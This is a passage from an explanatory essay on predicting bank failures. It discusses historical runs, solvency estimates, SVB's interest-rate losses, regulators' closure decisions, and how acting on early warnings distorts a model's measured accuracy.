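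Correia and colleagues classed a failure as a run if deposits fell by more than 7.5%, as they did in 58% of the earlier failures. The model predicted failures with runs almost as well as failures in general, with an AUC of 0.839 against 0.851. Runs therefore mostly closed banks whose financial accounts were already weak.

But a weak bank may still be solvent, and a run could close one that would have recovered. To estimate how often this happened, Correia and colleagues compared what each failed bank owed with what the government's receiver later collected from its assets. Let R be the share of the assets' stated value that the receiver collected, ρ the share of value lost because of the closure itself, and *v* the extra value of the bank as a going business. The bank was insolvent even without a run if

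R(1 + *v*) / (1 − ρ) < debts / assets.

For example, a receiver might collect 52% of a failed bank's stated assets, the average, when the bank owed 80%. If the closure destroyed 10% of the assets' value and the business was worth an extra 5%, the bank would have been worth about 61% of its stated assets without the run, which is less than it owed, so it would still have been insolvent.

By this test, 81% of the banks that failed before 1935 were insolvent, assuming that closure destroyed no value and the business had no extra value. The share is 60% with the example's figures of 10% and 5%, and 31% if both figures are 20%. Runs on solvent banks could account for under 8% of failures under the first assumptions and 22% if both figures are 10%.

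Half of the receiverships lasted six years or more, so some of the low recoveries may reflect slumps after the closure. But in their first assessments, examiners judged on average only 36% of a failed bank's assets to be good, and these assessments closely predicted what receivers later collected. The final article concludes that the main cause of failure is "almost always and everywhere a deterioration of bank fundamentals". This is plausible for most of the historical failures, but the estimates are also consistent with a sizeable minority of banks that might have survived without a run.

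### The runs that banks survived

A study of failed banks leaves out every run that a bank survived. *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) includes these runs by using language models to search digitised newspapers from 1863 to 1934, and finds 3,984 runs on individual banks. Hindsight is less of a risk here than when a language model forecasts failure, because the models only had to extract events that newspapers had reported.

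Most of these runs did not end in failure. A run raised a national bank's chance of failing that year by 38 percentage points, from a normal level of under 1%. The outcome depended heavily on the bank's condition. Banks in the weakest tenth failed in 59% of runs, while those in the strongest tenth seldom failed. Strong banks survived by paying depositors, borrowing from other banks or getting new money from their owners. In 28% of the runs that did not end in failure, the bank temporarily suspended withdrawals.

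Banks' accounts predicted runs much less accurately than failures. Correia and colleagues predicted runs better when they added information from outside the bank, such as a falling stock market, local business failures or runs on other banks in the city. Banks were more likely to fail after a run that followed local business failures than after one that followed runs on neighbouring banks, probably because in the second case frightened depositors were withdrawing from sound banks too.

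They also identified 53 runs that newspapers attributed to rumour or confusion rather than a real problem. Only about six of these banks (11%) failed, and those were weak or fraudulent. The evidence is suggestive, but newspapers may have been more likely to call a rumour false once the bank had survived, which would make such runs look less harmful than they were.

An early-warning model based on accounting data is therefore better at finding banks that could not survive a run than at predicting which banks will have one. Supervisors can use it to decide which banks need more capital, but they need other information, such as daily deposit flows, to know when a run is starting.

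### Losses that reported income leaves out

SVB fits this history if its bonds are valued at market prices, because by that measure it had almost no capital when the run began. Judged by its reported income, it was sound. Its funding would also have appeared safe in the 2026 model, because noncore funding excludes ordinary deposits, insured or not, and SVB's customers kept most of their money in accounts they could empty at once.

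Two banking consultants, Brian Graham and Bert Ely, objected in American Banker that the study's measure of solvency omits interest-rate risk. Verner acknowledged that the measure does not count the fall in value of long-term assets when rates rise. He replied that loan losses seem to matter more in the typical failure, although interest-rate risk matters in some episodes, including 2023. This is a fair defence of the study's account of history, but supervisors also have to watch for failures that are not typical.

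It would be easy to subtract bond losses from capital and add uninsured deposits as a predictor, but harder to estimate their weights, because only a few failures since 1959 resemble SVB's. Savings and loan associations would supply more examples, since they held long-term mortgages when interest rates soared in the early 1980s, but Correia and colleagues left such institutions out of their data.

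A stress test does not need past examples. A supervisor can calculate each bank's capital if interest rates rose by three percentage points and half its uninsured depositors left, much as the FDIC's Real Estate Stress Test simulated a repeat of the New England slump. The weakness is that someone has to choose the scenario before the danger is obvious.

### Closure as a supervisor's decision

A high AUC may also partly reflect how slowly regulators close banks. Imagine that losses take six months to make a bank insolvent and that a model uses year-end accounts. It ranks any bank with visible losses above 99% of the survivors and ranks the rest at random. If regulators close each bank as soon as it is insolvent, only about half of the failing banks will have filed year-end accounts that show losses, and the AUC is

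0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

If regulators wait another year, every failing bank will have filed such accounts, and the AUC will be 0.99. The model and the banks' losses do not change between the two cases.

Correia and colleagues suggest that modern failures may be easier to predict than those before 1934 partly because supervisors delay closing banks, and also because accounts are better and lending booms are larger. But owners and depositors, not supervisors, decided when most of the earlier banks closed, and the AUC for those failures was still 0.85, so delay by supervisors can explain at most part of the modern AUC. The earlier depositors were also slow to act. More detailed models, applied to the last accounts of the banks that failed, put the chance of failure within three years above 20% for nearly half of them.

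Slow closure also makes the number of failures easier to forecast. When Correia and colleagues averaged their forecasts over all banks, the averages accounted for 81% of the variation in the yearly failure rate from 1970 to 2024, but only 38% before 1935. In the crisis that began in 2007, failures peaked in 2010, after the losses had appeared in several years of accounts.

In *Supervising Failing Banks* (2025), Correia, Luck and Verner studied closure decisions directly, using confidential examination records. Regulators prefer to close a bank on a Friday so that a buyer can reopen it on Monday. Of the 557 commercial banks that failed from 2000 to 2023, all but 28 closed on a Friday. Before deposit insurance, failures were spread evenly across the week. But the count slightly overstates regulators' control, because SVB also closed on a Friday, and depositors had forced that decision.

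One year ahead, examiners' CAMELS ratings alone predicted these closures with an AUC of 0.96, and 70% of the ratings in a bank's last year were a 5. At longer horizons, simple accounting measures predicted closures better than ratings. The one-year result is partly circular, because the agencies that rate a bank also help decide whether it closes. It shows that the closures seldom surprised supervisors, but not that supervisors could have predicted failures they had no part in deciding.

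Supervisors also influence the accounts that the models use. In the quarter after an examination, a bank within a year of failure had a 30% chance of revising its reported equity downwards. In the five years before failure, the average failing bank's equity fell by about 9% of assets, and about 4 points of that came from revisions to earlier reports. Revisions this large could leak more information into tests on failing banks than Gunther and Moore found for downgrades. In a revised version of the study, Correia and colleagues stress that closure decisions depend mainly on book equity, which supervision partly determines.

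To measure how much the choice of supervisor matters, they relied on two facts: federal and state examiners take turns at many state-chartered banks, and federal examiners are stricter. If a state agency had led a bank's last examination before Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, federal examiners were likely to lead the next one. Banks due for a federal examination were similar to those due for a state examination in size, capital, profits and ratings, so later differences between the two groups should come from the examiners.

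Stricter supervision raised a bank's chance of failing during the crisis by 3.2 percentage points, compared with an average failure rate of 3.4%. It also made failing banks close about a year sooner and lowered the FDIC's losses by about 9% of the banks' assets. But it reduced lending. The experiment covers only state-chartered banks with less than $10 billion of assets and good ratings before the crisis, so the effect on a bank like SVB could be quite different.

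This supports what Thomson's results had suggested, that recorded closures partly reflect how regulators behave. Two banks with the same accounts can have different recorded outcomes because of who examined them, so even a perfect model of banks' finances would get some closures wrong.

### When a warning changes the outcome

Once supervisors act on a model's warnings, the banks they save count as false alarms. Take the 10,000 banks described above, 34 of which would fail if nobody intervened. The model flags 31 of these and 997 others. Examiners visit every flagged bank and save some of them:

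| Banks saved after a warning | Recorded failures | Of these, flagged | Apparent share of failures caught | Apparent precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34 | 31 | 91% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 24 | 21 | 88% | 2.0% |
| 25 | 9 | 6 | 67% | 0.6% |

The model is equally good in all three rows, but it looks worse as its warnings become more useful. Someone judging it by the last row might replace it with a less accurate model.

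Retraining makes the problem worse, because the saved banks enter the new data as weak banks that survived. In the last row, a retrained model would give banks with such accounts about a 0.6% chance of failing, when their chance without a visit is 3%. If supervisors visit only banks above 1%, they would stop visiting these banks, and the failures would return. Retraining again a few years later would raise the estimates. The retrained model estimates the chance of failure given the usual visits, but a supervisor deciding whether to visit a bank needs to know the chance without one.

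A warning can also make a recorded failure more likely. It may bring in stricter examiners, who require the bank to write down its loans. The write-downs can push its capital below the legal minimum and lead to closure. The warning then counts as correct, although the bank might have stayed open without it. The closure is therefore weak evidence that the model was right, even though closing the bank may well have been the right decision, as the lower costs to the FDIC suggest.

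So a model's measured accuracy can be too high or too low, and counts of failures and warnings are not enough to determine which. Supervisors can reduce the problem by recording each warning, its date and their response. They can then compare banks just above the cutoff with banks just below it, which have nearly the same risk but get different treatment. Any sudden difference in outcomes at the cutoff is probably an effect of the warning.

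Supervisors could also choose at random which banks in the middle of the ranking get an extra visit, while still visiting all of the riskiest. As with the examiners' rotation, the two groups would then differ only by chance. But if 1% of such banks fail in a year, a trial with 500 banks in each group would have about five failures among those without an extra visit, far too few to measure the effect. Supervisors would have to judge the visits by a more common outcome, such as a fall in capital, and should measure it from accounts that examiners have checked equally carefully in both groups.
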